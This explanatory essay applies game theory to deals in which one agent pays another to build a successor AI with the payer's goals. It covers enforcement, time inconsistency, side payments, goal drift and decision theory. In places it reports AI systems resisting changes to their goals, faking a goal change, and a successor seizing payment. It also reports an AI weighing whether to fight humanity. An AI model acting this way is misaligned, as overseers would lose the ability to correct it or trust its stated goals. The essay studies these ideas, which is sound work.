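# Paying another agent to build an AI with your goals, and why such deals are hard to enforce

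## What is the deal, and what would it take for it to hold?

In a deal over an AI's goals, one agent, the payer, offers something of value to another, the builder, who can create a powerful new AI. The builder would by default give the AI the builder's own goals, but under the deal gives it the payer's goals instead. The AI that the builder makes is called the successor. The builder and payer can be people, companies, states or AI systems, as long as each has goals and acts on them.

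Such a deal can leave both sides better off, because the payer may value the AI's service more than the builder does. But it is hard to enforce. Once the payer has its AI, it has little reason to pay, and if the builder is paid first, it has little reason to build the AI as agreed. By then, the new AI may also be stronger than any court or state the injured party could turn to.

The general problem is much older than AI. Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, describes exchange as always sequential. One side does its part before the other, so at least one party can go back on the bargain. Nobody will enter even a profitable exchange unless the other party can commit beforehand to doing its part. Lenders face this problem with borrowers, workers with employers, and investors with governments that could seize their assets. Greif studies the institutions, such as courts, credit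 bureaus and business networks, that have made exchange possible anyway.

### How the purchase differs from an order for software

A customer who orders ordinary software can run the program, compare it with the specification, withhold the final payment, ask for repairs and, as a last resort, sue. The program has no goals of its own to pursue in the dispute, and a court can deal with it as well after delivery as before.

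The payer is buying a successor's disposition to act on particular goals, including in situations that nobody foresaw when the parties agreed. The successor may become more powerful than both parties, and perhaps than everyone else. The handover is the moment after which neither party can change, stop or punish the successor. It need not coincide with delivery, and might come when the builder switches the system on or only after a long period of growth. Wrong goals can still be repaired before the handover, but are permanent afterwards.

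In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) studied a similar problem called robust delegation, in which an agent wants to make a more intelligent successor to help it reach its goals. They write that the initial agent has all of the power, because it decides exactly what successor to make, and yet the successor also has all of the power, because it is far more intelligent. A purchase adds a third party, the payer, which has neither kind of power because it does not design the successor and could not overrule it once it is built.

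The difficulty of enforcing the deal depends heavily on a strong assumption, that the successor becomes more powerful than everyone else. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish environments by how much an advanced AI has to care about other agents. It may be so much more powerful than the others that it need not worry about how they treat it. It may face a few agents strong enough to matter, or many equals among whom a small disadvantage is fatal. Only in the first case has the successor clearly passed the handover. In the others, other agents can still hurt it, so some of the ordinary means of enforcement remain.

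The deal also assumes that the builder is technically able to give the successor whichever goals it chooses. Demski and Garrabrant list this among the open problems, because the successor would have to learn the goals of an agent that is less intelligent than itself and inconsistent. Enforcement becomes an issue only once a builder can do this, since otherwise it can't deliver what the other agent would be paying for.

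### What each side stands to gain

Economists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The function need not measure feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that many theorists apply it to any entity that chooses consistently, whether a person, a firm, a country or a bee. Miller and colleagues use the stock example of a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips in the universe. An agent that ranks possible successors by its own utility function will normally prefer one that shares it, so the payer has to offer something to get a successor with the payer's goals instead.

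The simplest kind of utility number only shows the order in which an agent ranks outcomes. An agent that assigns three outcomes utilities of 3, 2 and 1 has the same preferences as one that assigns them 7,326, 12.6 and minus a million, so it makes no sense to add one agent's utility to another's. The worked example therefore uses units of a resource that the parties can transfer and that both want more of.

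In the example, the builder makes only one successor. A successor that serves the payer is worth 100 units to the payer, in resources the payer can transfer, and one that serves the builder is worth 60 units to the builder. Neither is worth anything to the other party. Building costs nothing, and the parties agree on a price of 80.

| | Builder | Payer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal (the successor serves the builder) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
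| Deal that both parties keep (the successor serves the payer, who pays 80) | 80 | 20 | 100 |

At a price of 80, each party ends 20 units better off than without the deal. At any price P, the builder ends with P and the payer with 100 − P, so the builder gains if P is above 60 and the payer gains if P is below 100. The price of 80 is just the midpoint of that range. The deal creates 40 extra units, and the price determines how the parties split them. At 65, for example, the builder gains 5 and the payer 35. If the payer's successor were worth 60 and the builder's 100, no price would suit both.

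The 80 units are a side payment, meaning a transfer between the parties that changes what one of them does but is separate from the main action, which here is choosing the successor's goals. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) gives the same bounds in general form: a payer will offer at most what it would lose if the other player deviated (100 in the example), and the receiver will accept any payment that covers its gain from deviating (60). The paper bases the payer's limit on the worst case because the payer may not know the other player's utility function. A payer that did not know the builder's gain would still know its own limit of 100, but it might open with an offer below 60, which the builder would have no reason to accept.

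The payment also has to depend on what the builder does. An unconditional promise of 80 units would add 80 to both of the builder's options and leave its choice unchanged. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), the players arrange payments in rounds before they act. In each round, every player publicly commits to pay certain amounts in certain outcomes, up to a fixed cap, which changes the game's payoffs. The players then either go through another round or play the altered game. A payer with a cap of 20 units a round would need four rounds to attach 80 units to the outcome "the successor serves the payer". The builder would then choose between 60 and 80, and would build for the payer.

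That calculation works because the payments happen automatically once the outcome is known. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) also studies binding offers that depend on what the other player does, and finds that players do not always reach an efficient result, even with complete information and costless contracts. The deal over the successor is simpler than many of the games in the paper because only the builder makes a choice about the AI. A binding offer of anything between 60 and 100 would work, but neither party can assume that an offer will bind.

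### Promises and reasoning from the end

A credible promise is one that its maker will still have reason to keep when the time comes. Miller and colleagues illustrate a promise that is not credible with a game between an AI and a woman called Alice. Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the AI promises her a reward if she plays Nice. The AI would rather give the reward and have Alice play Nice than give nothing and have her play Mean. But once Alice has played Nice, giving her the reward would only leave the AI worse off. Alice sees this coming and plays Mean, so the AI does worse than if it could have bound itself to keep the promise. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when the AI announces it but no longer the best when the AI has to carry it out.

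*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself so that going back would be impossible or carry a penalty, and that the commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. For a deal to be both made and kept, the builder must bind itself and the payer must believe that it will follow through. If the payer isn't convinced, there will be no deal even if the builder has bound itself, and if the payer believes an empty promise, the deal will be made and then broken.

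One tests a promise by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move of an interaction to the first. The first step is to work out what the party with the last move would do if that point arrived. The next is to work out what the party before it would do expecting that, and so on back to the start. Greif uses a two-move game, which a loan can illustrate (the figures are invented but meet his conditions). A lender can lend 10 units to a borrower, who turns them into 20 and owes 15. If the borrower repays, each gains 5 units. If the borrower keeps everything, the borrower gains 20 and the lender loses 10.

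The borrower moves last and can either repay and keep 5 or default and keep 20. With nothing else at stake, the borrower defaults. The lender expects this and does not lend, since lending would lose 10 and not lending loses nothing. Even a sincere promise to repay doesn't change this, so each misses a gain of 5.

Simple backward induction assumes that the game has a definite end, that each party sees every earlier move, and that each is rational and knows the other is too. People do not always behave as it predicts. In bargaining experiments, many turn down small offers that would have left them richer, apparently because they find them unfair, and a person may repay a debt out of honour. The method shows how far a promise can be relied on when self-interest is the only reason to keep it. When the stakes are very high, a careful party would want more assurance than the other side's sense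 of honour.

In ordinary commerce, that further support usually comes from outside enforcement, in which someone other than the parties punishes or corrects a breach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes and illustrates the problem with two neighbours who agree to help build each other's houses. Once the first house is built, its owner can break the promise, having had the neighbour's labour for nothing. Hobbes's remedy was a government that punishes promise-breakers severely enough to make breaking a promise worse for them than keeping it. In the loan, a fine of 16 units for default is enough, because the borrower would end with 4 units after defaulting and 5 after repaying. The borrower therefore repays, and the lender, foreseeing this, lends. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) mentions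 government-backed currency, credit cards and consumer protection rules as everyday arrangements that reassure buyers and sellers that the other side will deliver or pay.

A deal can hold without a state to enforce it. Greif points to social sanctions and the loss of reputation and future business, which can support exchange without any court. Dafoe and colleagues add that a party can sometimes bind itself by attaching a penalty to one of its options or by removing the option, as an invading army does when it burns its boats.

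### What a working deal needs

A deal to buy a successor will hold only if both parties gain from it, each can tell whether the other has done its part, and breaking the deal would lose either party more than it gained.

The example is set up so that both parties gain at any price between 60 and 100, which meets the requirement of mutual gain. In practice the parties must also recognise the gain, and Greif shows how that can fail. Suppose that only one party knows whether an exchange is worthwhile. If that party would profit from misleading the other, the other has no reason to believe its assurances, and an exchange that would benefit both may not take place. A builder that says it can deliver a successor worth 100 units is in this position, because a builder that could not deliver one would say the same.

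The builder can easily check its payment by counting the units it receives, but the payer has the harder task of finding out which goals a machine has. Checking, before or after the fact, that the successor has the agreed goals is called verification. Miller and colleagues describe a similar requirement for an AI that changes its own goals to win better treatment. The change can benefit the AI only if other agents can at least partly observe its goals, since otherwise they have no reason to behave differently. The reasoning from the last move also fails when the payer cannot detect a breach, because the payer then cannot make its own move depend on what the builder did.

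The penalty needed to deter a breach depends on how likely the breach is to be detected. Suppose a party gains G by breaching the deal, is caught with probability q, and incurs a penalty F if caught. If it cares only about its average payoff, it will keep the deal only when q × F is greater than G. In the loan example, the borrower ends up 15 units better off by defaulting than by repaying, so a fine of 16 is enough if the court catches every defaulter. If the court catches half of them, the fine must exceed 30. As q approaches zero, the necessary penalty grows without limit and eventually exceeds everything the party has to lose.

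Greif also lists what one must know before relying on any system of sanctions: what the penalty is, how news of a breach travels, who applies the penalty, why the enforcers do not shirk, and why offenders do not flee. In an ordinary sale, the answers are so familiar that few buyers ask. When the deal is to build a successor AI, each answer must remain true after the handover, or the penalty must be applied before the handover.

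## When would an agent agree to build an AI with someone else's goals?

An agent judges a change of goals by the goals it has at the time, so it normally builds successors that share them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that this would lead almost all AI systems to protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to win games of chess. The robot would resist an attempt to make it care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess, even though it might be content with both games after the change.

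The same reasoning applies to building another agent. Omohundro expects AI systems to build proxies (agents that promote their makers' utility functions), partly to insure against their own destruction. A builder that gave a powerful agent different goals would lose this insurance and create a rival for the resources it needs.

### Exceptions to the rule

The transcript of Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes three exceptions, which all arise because an AI has to store its utility function physically. An AI's utility function might refer to the stored function itself, for example by rewarding time during which the stored function has the value zero. The AI would best satisfy that function by overwriting it. An AI short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. Or an AI might add a desire for revenge and show it to an opponent. Acting on the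 desire would leave the AI worse off, but an opponent who believed in it would be less likely to attack. Omohundro credits the revenge case to the researcher Carl Shulman and finds it the most interesting because he thinks the other two are unlikely to matter in practice.

Revenge is also the closest of these to a purchase, because the AI gains from how another agent responds to its new goals. By 2013 Omohundro had added cases that are closer still. A very poor system might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. A defeated military system would rather keep only some of its original goals than be destroyed, and a criminal one might accept law-abiding goals to stay out of prison.

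All these systems expect to do badly at their current goals if they refuse. The builder in the worked example is not desperate, but it would accept a lower price if it were poorer. If it had only a 50% chance of finishing a successor without the payer's money, keeping its goals would be worth 30 units on average, and it would accept any offer worth more than that.

Miller and colleagues think three conditions cover most cases in which an AI would change its own goals. The AI must expect to do better by its old utility function if it adopts a new one. It must also care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. They think the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient by itself, but unlikely to hold without the other two. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would probably keep its goals, since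 it would need nothing from anyone.

A purchase differs from these cases because the builder's goals don't change. The payer has to observe the successor's goals rather than the builder's, and the builder can spend the payment on whatever it wanted before. The payment must therefore keep its value once the successor is powerful. If the successor could confiscate the 80 units, they would be worth much less than 80 to the builder.

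### Why not keep the old goals and act differently?

It may seem that an AI can't achieve its current goals better by replacing them. Suppose an AI changes its utility function from U, for which the best behaviour is π, to U′, for which the best behaviour is π′. The change leaves the AI better off by U only if π′ scores higher on U than π does, but π is by definition the best behaviour for U. And if π′ did score higher, the AI could apparently adopt that behaviour and keep U.

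Miller and colleagues reply that the best behaviour for U can include changing U. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions. The villain threatens to shoot the agent, and then destroy everything it values, unless it adopts a new utility function. The villain can see from the scanner whether U has changed, so no behaviour that leaves U in place will work. Once the agent takes this into account, the change is part of π.

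A builder that could get paid for only pretending to build for the payer would collect 80 units and keep a successor worth 60, for a total of 140. Building as agreed is therefore its best choice only if the payment depends on the successor's real goals, which the scanner has to detect. Miller and colleagues accept this, and expect an AI to prefer faking a change to making one whenever it can get away with it.

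### The price range

The price range of 60 to 100 in the worked example assumes that neither party gets anything from an AI that serves the other, which will be false if their goals overlap. Let B be the value to the builder of a successor with the builder's goals, and b the value to the builder of one with the payer's goals. Let V be the value to the payer of a successor with the payer's goals, and v the value to the payer of one with the builder's goals. The builder accepts a price P if P + b is greater than B, and the payer accepts if V − P is greater than v. A deal is therefore possible at any price for which

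B − b < P < V − v.

With B = 60, b = 10, V = 100 and v = 30, the range is 50 to 70. The overlap reduces both the builder's loss from the sale and the payer's benefit from it, and the gain they can share falls from 40 units to 20. Building costs do not affect the range if they are the same for both successors. But if the payer's goals cost 15 units more to build in, perhaps because they are harder to specify, the builder's minimum rises by 15.

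Distrust also narrows the price range. Suppose the payer in the original example must pay first and thinks the builder will deliver with probability r. If the payer cares only about its average result, it will pay at most 100r. The range is then 60 to 80 at r = 0.8, and it disappears at r = 0.6. Similarly, a builder that must build first and expects to be paid with probability s needs a price above 60/s, which reaches the payer's limit of 100 when s is 0.6.

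So the parties may accept some chance that a deal will fail if it is attractive enough. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on whether to make binding agreements before AI transforms the economy, makes the same point.

The parties may also misjudge the value of what they are trading. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A builder could make the same mistake by valuing its own successor at 60 units when, with more thought, it would have said 200. It would then sell for 80 and lose 120.

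Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10%, and letting an agreed-upon AI model void deals that were unwise when they were made. A cap would help a builder only if the new AI could serve both parties in fixed proportions. The model would have to void a deal before the handover, because nobody could enforce its decision afterwards.

### Where the gains come from

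The simplest reason for a deal is that the payer values the AI's service more than the builder does, which can happen even if they agree on all the facts. Forethought gives the example of Ava and Ben, who each expect to hold 50 units of resources whatever happens. A certain moral theory has a 10% chance of turning out to be right. Ava thinks each unit would do a hundred times as much good if it is, while Ben values units equally in either case.

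Ben sells Ava all 50 of the units he would hold if the theory is right, for 6 of the units she would hold if it is wrong. His average holding rises slightly, from 50 to 50.4, while the expected value of Ava's holdings rises from 545 to about 1,040 by her own measure. The number of units Ben has limits her gain, however much she values them. An agent paying for an AI could make the same kind of bargain if it cared most about futures in which the builder's AI became very powerful. It would offer to pay for its goals only in those futures.

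A deal can also arise because the builder has diminishing returns: each additional unit of resources adds less to its utility than the one before. Suppose the builder's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, a common way to model this. If its successor would bring it 10,000 units, it could give up 9,000 of them and its utility would fall only from 4 to 3. A payer whose utility rises in direct proportion to its resources would value those 9,000 units far more than the builder does.

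Diminishing returns also make an agent risk-averse, so that it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the future is rich and 10 if it is poor, and the two futures are equally likely. Annie cares only about the average, so she values the gamble at 55 units. Bob has logarithmic utility, so he values it the same as a guaranteed 31.6 units.

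Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the future is rich, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it is poor. Annie's average rises to 66 units, and Bob values his new gamble as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units. Similarly, a cautious builder that is unsure whether its project will succeed could gain by selling to a less cautious payer.

### When both sides are risk-averse

Two parties can gain from a deal even if they are equally cautious and value the prize equally, as long as neither knows who will win it. Forethought illustrates this with the United States and China. Each has an even chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner could take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility (base 10), so winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. The gamble therefore has an expected utility of 2, the same as a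 guaranteed 100 units. If they agree beforehand to take 5,000 units each, both get fifty times the guaranteed amount they would value as much as the gamble.

More generally, a side with probability p of winning values its gamble at 10 to the power 4p. The surplus the two sides can share by making a deal is the 10,000 units minus the value each side places on its gamble.

| Probability that the stronger side wins | Surplus in units | Share of all resources |
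|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 879 | 8.8% |

The surplus shrinks because a side that is almost sure to win has little use for insurance. An equal split suits both sides only while the stronger side's chance of winning is below about 92%. At 99%, the stronger side would want at least 91% of the resources. Once it knows it has won, it wants all 10,000 units, and the other side has nothing to offer it.

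Forethought argues that both sides should therefore prefer an early deal. Suppose the odds are even today, but tomorrow's news will raise one side's chance to 90%, and each side is equally likely to benefit. Waiting would reduce the surplus from 9,800 units to 6,016 whichever side the news favored. The stronger side might want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side could offer it a larger share of today's surplus and still be better off.

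These figures depend heavily on the utility function. If utility were the square root of resources, the even gamble would be worth as much as 2,550 units for certain, instead of 100, and the deal would only about double each side's position. If utility rose in proportion to resources, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units and an equal split would gain nothing. A state might well have strongly diminishing returns, since a tenth of the future's resources would be enough for most purposes. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has no such limit, so it would have much less reason to share.

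In this case, two powers divide resources, and neither buys an AI's goals. Two builders in a race could similarly agree that whichever finishes first will build a successor to serve both, but the winner would then be tempted to back out.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applies related reasoning to an AI that might overpower humanity but isn't confident that it would. A lower chance of success gives the AI less reason to fight, because it compares what it expects to gain from conflict with what it expects from cooperation. With Forethought's numbers, an AI with a 90% chance of winning would want at least 3,981 units to give up the fight, while one with a 50% chance would settle for a little over 100.

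### Selling one's goals more than once

So far each party has made one decision and judged it by one set of goals. An agent that changes its own goals will judge the next offer by its new goals, and may accept one it would have refused before.

Miller and colleagues describe how a paperclip maximizer could end up working against paperclips. It first forms an alliance with an AI that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt goals that weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally, and each expects this to produce more of its favourite object. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals, and they agree.

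For example, suppose war would leave the allies with 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while giving in would bring 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the half-and-half goals, war scores 10 and giving in scores 50, so the paperclip maximizer gives in. By its original goal, it has exchanged 10 paperclips for none, and it will oppose paperclips from then on. The AI made each change voluntarily, and each was acceptable by the goals it had at the time.

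Miller and colleagues propose a safeguard in the first change. The AI would give some weight to thumbtacks, but would also make itself strongly averse to any later change that left it worse off by the standard of its original goal. With that aversion, it would have refused the third AI's terms.

The provision may make the AI's partner trust it less. A thumbtack maximizer wants its ally's new interest in thumbtacks to last. If the old paperclip goal still influences later changes, the next change might remove that interest, so the thumbtack maximizer will be wary. In a purchase, a builder that kept a similar safeguard in the successor would be delivering less than the payer asked for, and could expect a lower price. The payer needs protection too, because a successor that began with exactly the payer's goals could bargain them away in two steps, just as the paperclip maximizer did.

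Goals can drift in this way without any threat. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Scott Alexander, 2012) illustrates this with a story about Gandhi, who would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But he accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity, perhaps saving lives. He then receives the same offer again.

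The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and stop at 95% of his old reluctance. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill already cares slightly less about pacifism. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing another five points, this one will go down to 90%, the next to 85%, and eventually he will be killing people. Refusing the first pill would prevent this, but he would be giving up a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice.

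Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit in advance and arrange a penalty for crossing it. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took more than five pills. The 95% Gandhi would want to move the limit to 90%, but he would lose the possessions if he took a sixth pill. This works only while the friend can carry out the instructions. If each pill also made Gandhi stronger, he could take his possessions back.

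A builder avoids this problem if it sells all of one successor's goals in a single deal, because its own goals stay the same and it has nothing left to sell. The problem arises if the builder sells only a small share of the goals and leaves the next sale to the successor. The successor would care slightly less than the builder about the remaining share, and its own successor would care even less.

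### When binding offers still miss the best outcome

Jackson and Wilkie found that binding offers do not always produce the efficient outcome, meaning the one with the highest total payoff. A deal over an AI may therefore need more than enforceable promises, even though economists, following Ronald Coase, often expect parties to reach an efficient outcome if they can bargain freely and know all the facts.

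In one of their examples, two players, A and B, can each pay 5 to provide one unit of something that benefits both, such as a public park. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

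Each player does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so both end with 0. Side payments seem to solve this. If each promises to pay the other 2 units for contributing, contributing becomes the best choice for both, and each ends with 2.

But each player also chooses which promise to make, and Jackson and Wilkie show that A can do better with a different one. Suppose B still promises A 2 units for contributing, but A now promises B 1.1 units for every contribution either of them makes.

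| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| A does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A is now better off not contributing, whatever B does. B expects this and contributes, since 0.1 is better than nothing. A ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, but the total has fallen from 4 to 3. B could do the same to A, so the original pair of promises would not last.

No other pair of promises would reliably produce the efficient outcome either. Jackson and Wilkie calculate what each player could secure if it were the only one able to make offers, which they call its solo payoff. With two players, an outcome can last only if it gives both at least their solo payoffs. In this example the solo payoffs are 3 each, or 6 in total, but the best outcome provides a total of only 4. The result depends on the numbers. In another example, each player gets 3 when both contribute and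 1 when neither does, and a lone contributor gets 0 while the other player gets 4. The solo payoffs are still 3 each, but the best outcome now provides a total of 6 and can last.

This difficulty doesn't arise when one agent simply pays another to build a successor, because only the builder chooses the AI's goals. Jackson and Wilkie find that binding offers can support the efficient outcome in a similar case, where a steel mill's output affects a laundry. The difficulty could return if both parties were building AIs and each tried to pay the other to change what it builds. Each might then design its offers to maximize its own share, even if the two AIs together produced less.

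Efficient outcomes are easier to support with more than two players. When there are only two, A could commit to contributing by promising to pay B a large sum if it did not, but B can undo this by promising to return the money. If A must also pay a third person, B would have to refund money it never received, which is too expensive. The third person needs no other role in the game, and Jackson and Wilkie compare the arrangement to placing deposits in escrow. They also suggest a contract that forbids any further contracts between the parties.

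Jackson and Wilkie had players announce offers simultaneously, but argued that taking turns would change little. *Alternate contracts for side payments*, however, found that alternating offers do better than simultaneous ones in two-player games, at least for one type of efficiency.

Another remedy is for the players to exchange fixed proportions of what they earn, so that each benefits when the other does well. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) prove that a large enough exchange always resolves a social dilemma, a situation in which individual self-interest leads to a worse result for the group.

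In the park example, suppose each player gives the other a share s of its payoff. If B contributes, A gets 2 by contributing and 4(1 − s) − s, or 4 − 5s, by not contributing, so contributing is better when s is above 0.4. If B does not contribute, A gets 5s − 1 by contributing and 0 otherwise, so contributing is better when s is above 0.2. Any share above 0.4 therefore makes contributing A's best choice whatever B does, and the same holds for B. At s = 0.5, the players always receive equal amounts, so both want the largest total and neither has a reason to make further offers. Willis and colleagues leave open how the players would bind themselves to hand over their shares.

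## Why would the payer refuse to pay once the AI exists?

Suppose the parties agree that the builder will deliver the successor first and the payer will hand over 80 units afterwards. The builder chooses whose goals the successor will serve. If it chooses the payer's goals, the payer then chooses whether to pay.

| | Builder | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| The builder builds for itself | 60 | 0 |
| The builder builds for the payer, who pays | 80 | 20 |
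| The builder builds for the payer, who does not pay | 0 | 100 |

Backward induction starts from the payer's choice, which comes last. Once the successor exists, the payer keeps 100 units by defaulting and 20 by paying, so it defaults. The builder foresees this, so it expects nothing from building for the payer and 60 units from building for itself. It therefore builds for itself, and each party ends up 20 units worse off than if the builder had built for the payer and been paid.

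Changing the price would not help. Whatever price P the payer promised, it later chooses between keeping 100 units and keeping 100 − P. A higher price increases the gain from defaulting, so the builder has no more reason to trust a promise of 95 than a promise of 65. A fine of more than 80 units would deter the payer if a court could always collect it, but no court could do so after the handover. The builder also loses its leverage at the handover, because it can demand payment for leaving the successor on only while it can still switch it off.

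### Time inconsistency

The payer may have meant its promise. When it makes the promise, paying is part of its best plan, because the deal would bring it 20 units and it would otherwise get nothing. Once the AI has been delivered, paying is a pure loss. Kydland and Prescott analysed this problem in government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

They call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that the government will choose its later policies the same way. A consistent policy can still be worse than the best plan the government could have made at the start. People act on what they expect the government to do later, so a plan for the second period influences what they do in the first. By the second period, people have already made their first-period choices, so a government that picks the best remaining option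 ignores the plan's influence on those choices.

The promised payment likewise affects the payer in two ways. It costs 80 units, and it leads the builder to deliver a successor worth 100. Before delivery, the payer weighs both effects and expects a net gain of 20. After delivery, it has the 100 units whether or not it pays, so paying would only lose it 80. Kydland and Prescott show that the two calculations agree only if the later policy doesn't affect people's earlier decisions, or if those decisions don't affect the policymaker's objective. Neither condition holds for the deal, because the builder acts on the payment it expects and the payer cares a great deal about what it builds.

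The patent example is the closest to buying an AI. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invest in research. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could use it, so the best policy is then to refuse the patent. Inventors who expected this would not invest. The same problem can undermine a warning. A government may prefer that nobody builds houses on a flood plain and announce that it won't protect any that are built. But people expect the government to find dams and levees worthwhile once the houses are there, so they build anyway.

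The policymaker in these examples considers all the future effects of each decision, and its goals stay the same, so shortsightedness is not the cause. But when the time comes to act, nothing makes it consider how people's earlier actions depended on what they expected it to choose. A more patient or more intelligent payer would therefore have the same reason to default.

The freedom to break a promise can even harm the party that has it. In the inflation model Kydland and Prescott use, unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expected. The government is tempted to surprise people with extra inflation, but people know this and expect the extra inflation. The economy ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment than if the government had been unable to choose extra inflation. Similarly, a payer that is free to default gets nothing, though it would get the deal and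 its 20 units if it were unable to default.

Kydland and Prescott propose replacing later discretion with rules, such as a law against building on the flood plain. This kind of rule could bind the payer only if someone could still enforce it after the handover.

In the game between an AI and Alice, the builder is in Alice's position and the payer is in the AI's. Miller and colleagues argue that threats fail for the same reason as promises. If the AI threatens to punish Alice for playing Mean and she does so anyway, carrying out the threat uses up resources and gains the AI nothing. A builder that threatened revenge for non-payment would face the same problem, even if it were still strong enough to take revenge. Miller and colleagues propose that the AI visibly change its own goals so that breaking its word would work against those goals.

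### The payer may take the payment back

Even if the payer pays, the builder could still lose the 80 units, because the most powerful agent is now the successor, which serves the payer. If those units would advance the payer's goals, the successor has a reason to take them back, and nobody can stop it.

Let t be the chance that the builder loses the payment this way. At a price of 80, the builder keeps 80(1 − t) units on average. It will accept the deal only if that is at least 60, so t can be at most 25%. The limit is about 8% at a price of 65, and 40% at a price of 100, which is everything the successor is worth to the payer. If the builder also thinks there is a 10% chance that the payer will never pay, a price of 80 is worth only 72(1 − t), and the limit falls from 25% to about 17%.

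The risk depends partly on the payer's goals. A payer that wants as many paperclips as possible could use all 80 units. A payer with strongly diminishing returns might gain so little from another 80 units that its successor would leave them alone, especially if it would have to fight for them.

The builder could ask for payment in a form it can use up before the handover, so that the successor could not recover it. This suits a builder that wants a comfortable life now. It is less useful to a builder with long-term aims, such as making paperclips, because the successor could melt the paperclips down and use the metal for something else.

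Paying before the successor exists would assure the builder of getting the money, but the successor could still take it back later. The payer would also have to worry that the builder will keep the money and build an AI with the builder's goals instead.

### The hitchhiker in the desert

Some decision theorists deny that a rational payer would default. Their usual test case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller's car has broken down in the desert, and the only driver nearby will rescue him for a reward, which he can pay only once he is home. He can't lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what is worse for himself. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him there.

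*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives numbers for the case. The reward is $1,000, dying in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The driver cannot enforce the promise after they arrive. She is like a builder that must deliver the AI before being paid, and the traveller is like the payer.

According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge each action by what it would cause. Once the traveller is in the city, paying can't cause the rescue, which has already happened, so he keeps the $1,000. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. This also leads him to refuse, because he already knows he is safe, and learning that he had paid would only tell him he was $1,000 poorer. Travellers who follow either theory can work this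 out in the desert, so they can't honestly say they will pay, and they usually die.

In functional decision theory, an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, rather than which single act would (Levinstein and Soares, 2020, *Cheating Death in Damascus*). The driver in effect has a model of the traveller's decision function. If the function's output in the city were "refuse", her model would probably have produced "refuse" too, and she would have driven away. The traveller therefore pays.

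An agent that follows updateless decision theory also pays, but for a different reason. According to Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an updateless agent works out the best policy for every situation it might observe. The best policy for "I can see that I am in the city" is to pay, and the agent doesn't revise it on arrival.

If the driver is equally accurate about both kinds of traveller, one who would pay has a 99% chance of paying $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying, for an average loss of $10,990. One who would refuse loses $990,000 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares consider results like this the strongest reason to accept the theory. They also point out that followers of the other theories would gladly bind themselves in advance to pay, if they could. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had.

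### Objections to paying

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that the earlier prediction is irrelevant once the agent is in the situation. He imagines someone who can escape ruin with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer and will never face anything similar again. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people they expect to refuse. Schwarz thinks this is absurd, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. Similarly, a payer that already has its successor could argue that refusing to pay can no longer affect the builder's decision to build it.

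In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill defends the related principle that an agent certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best outcome. A payer that is certain it will get 100 units if it defaults and 20 if it pays would violate this principle by paying.

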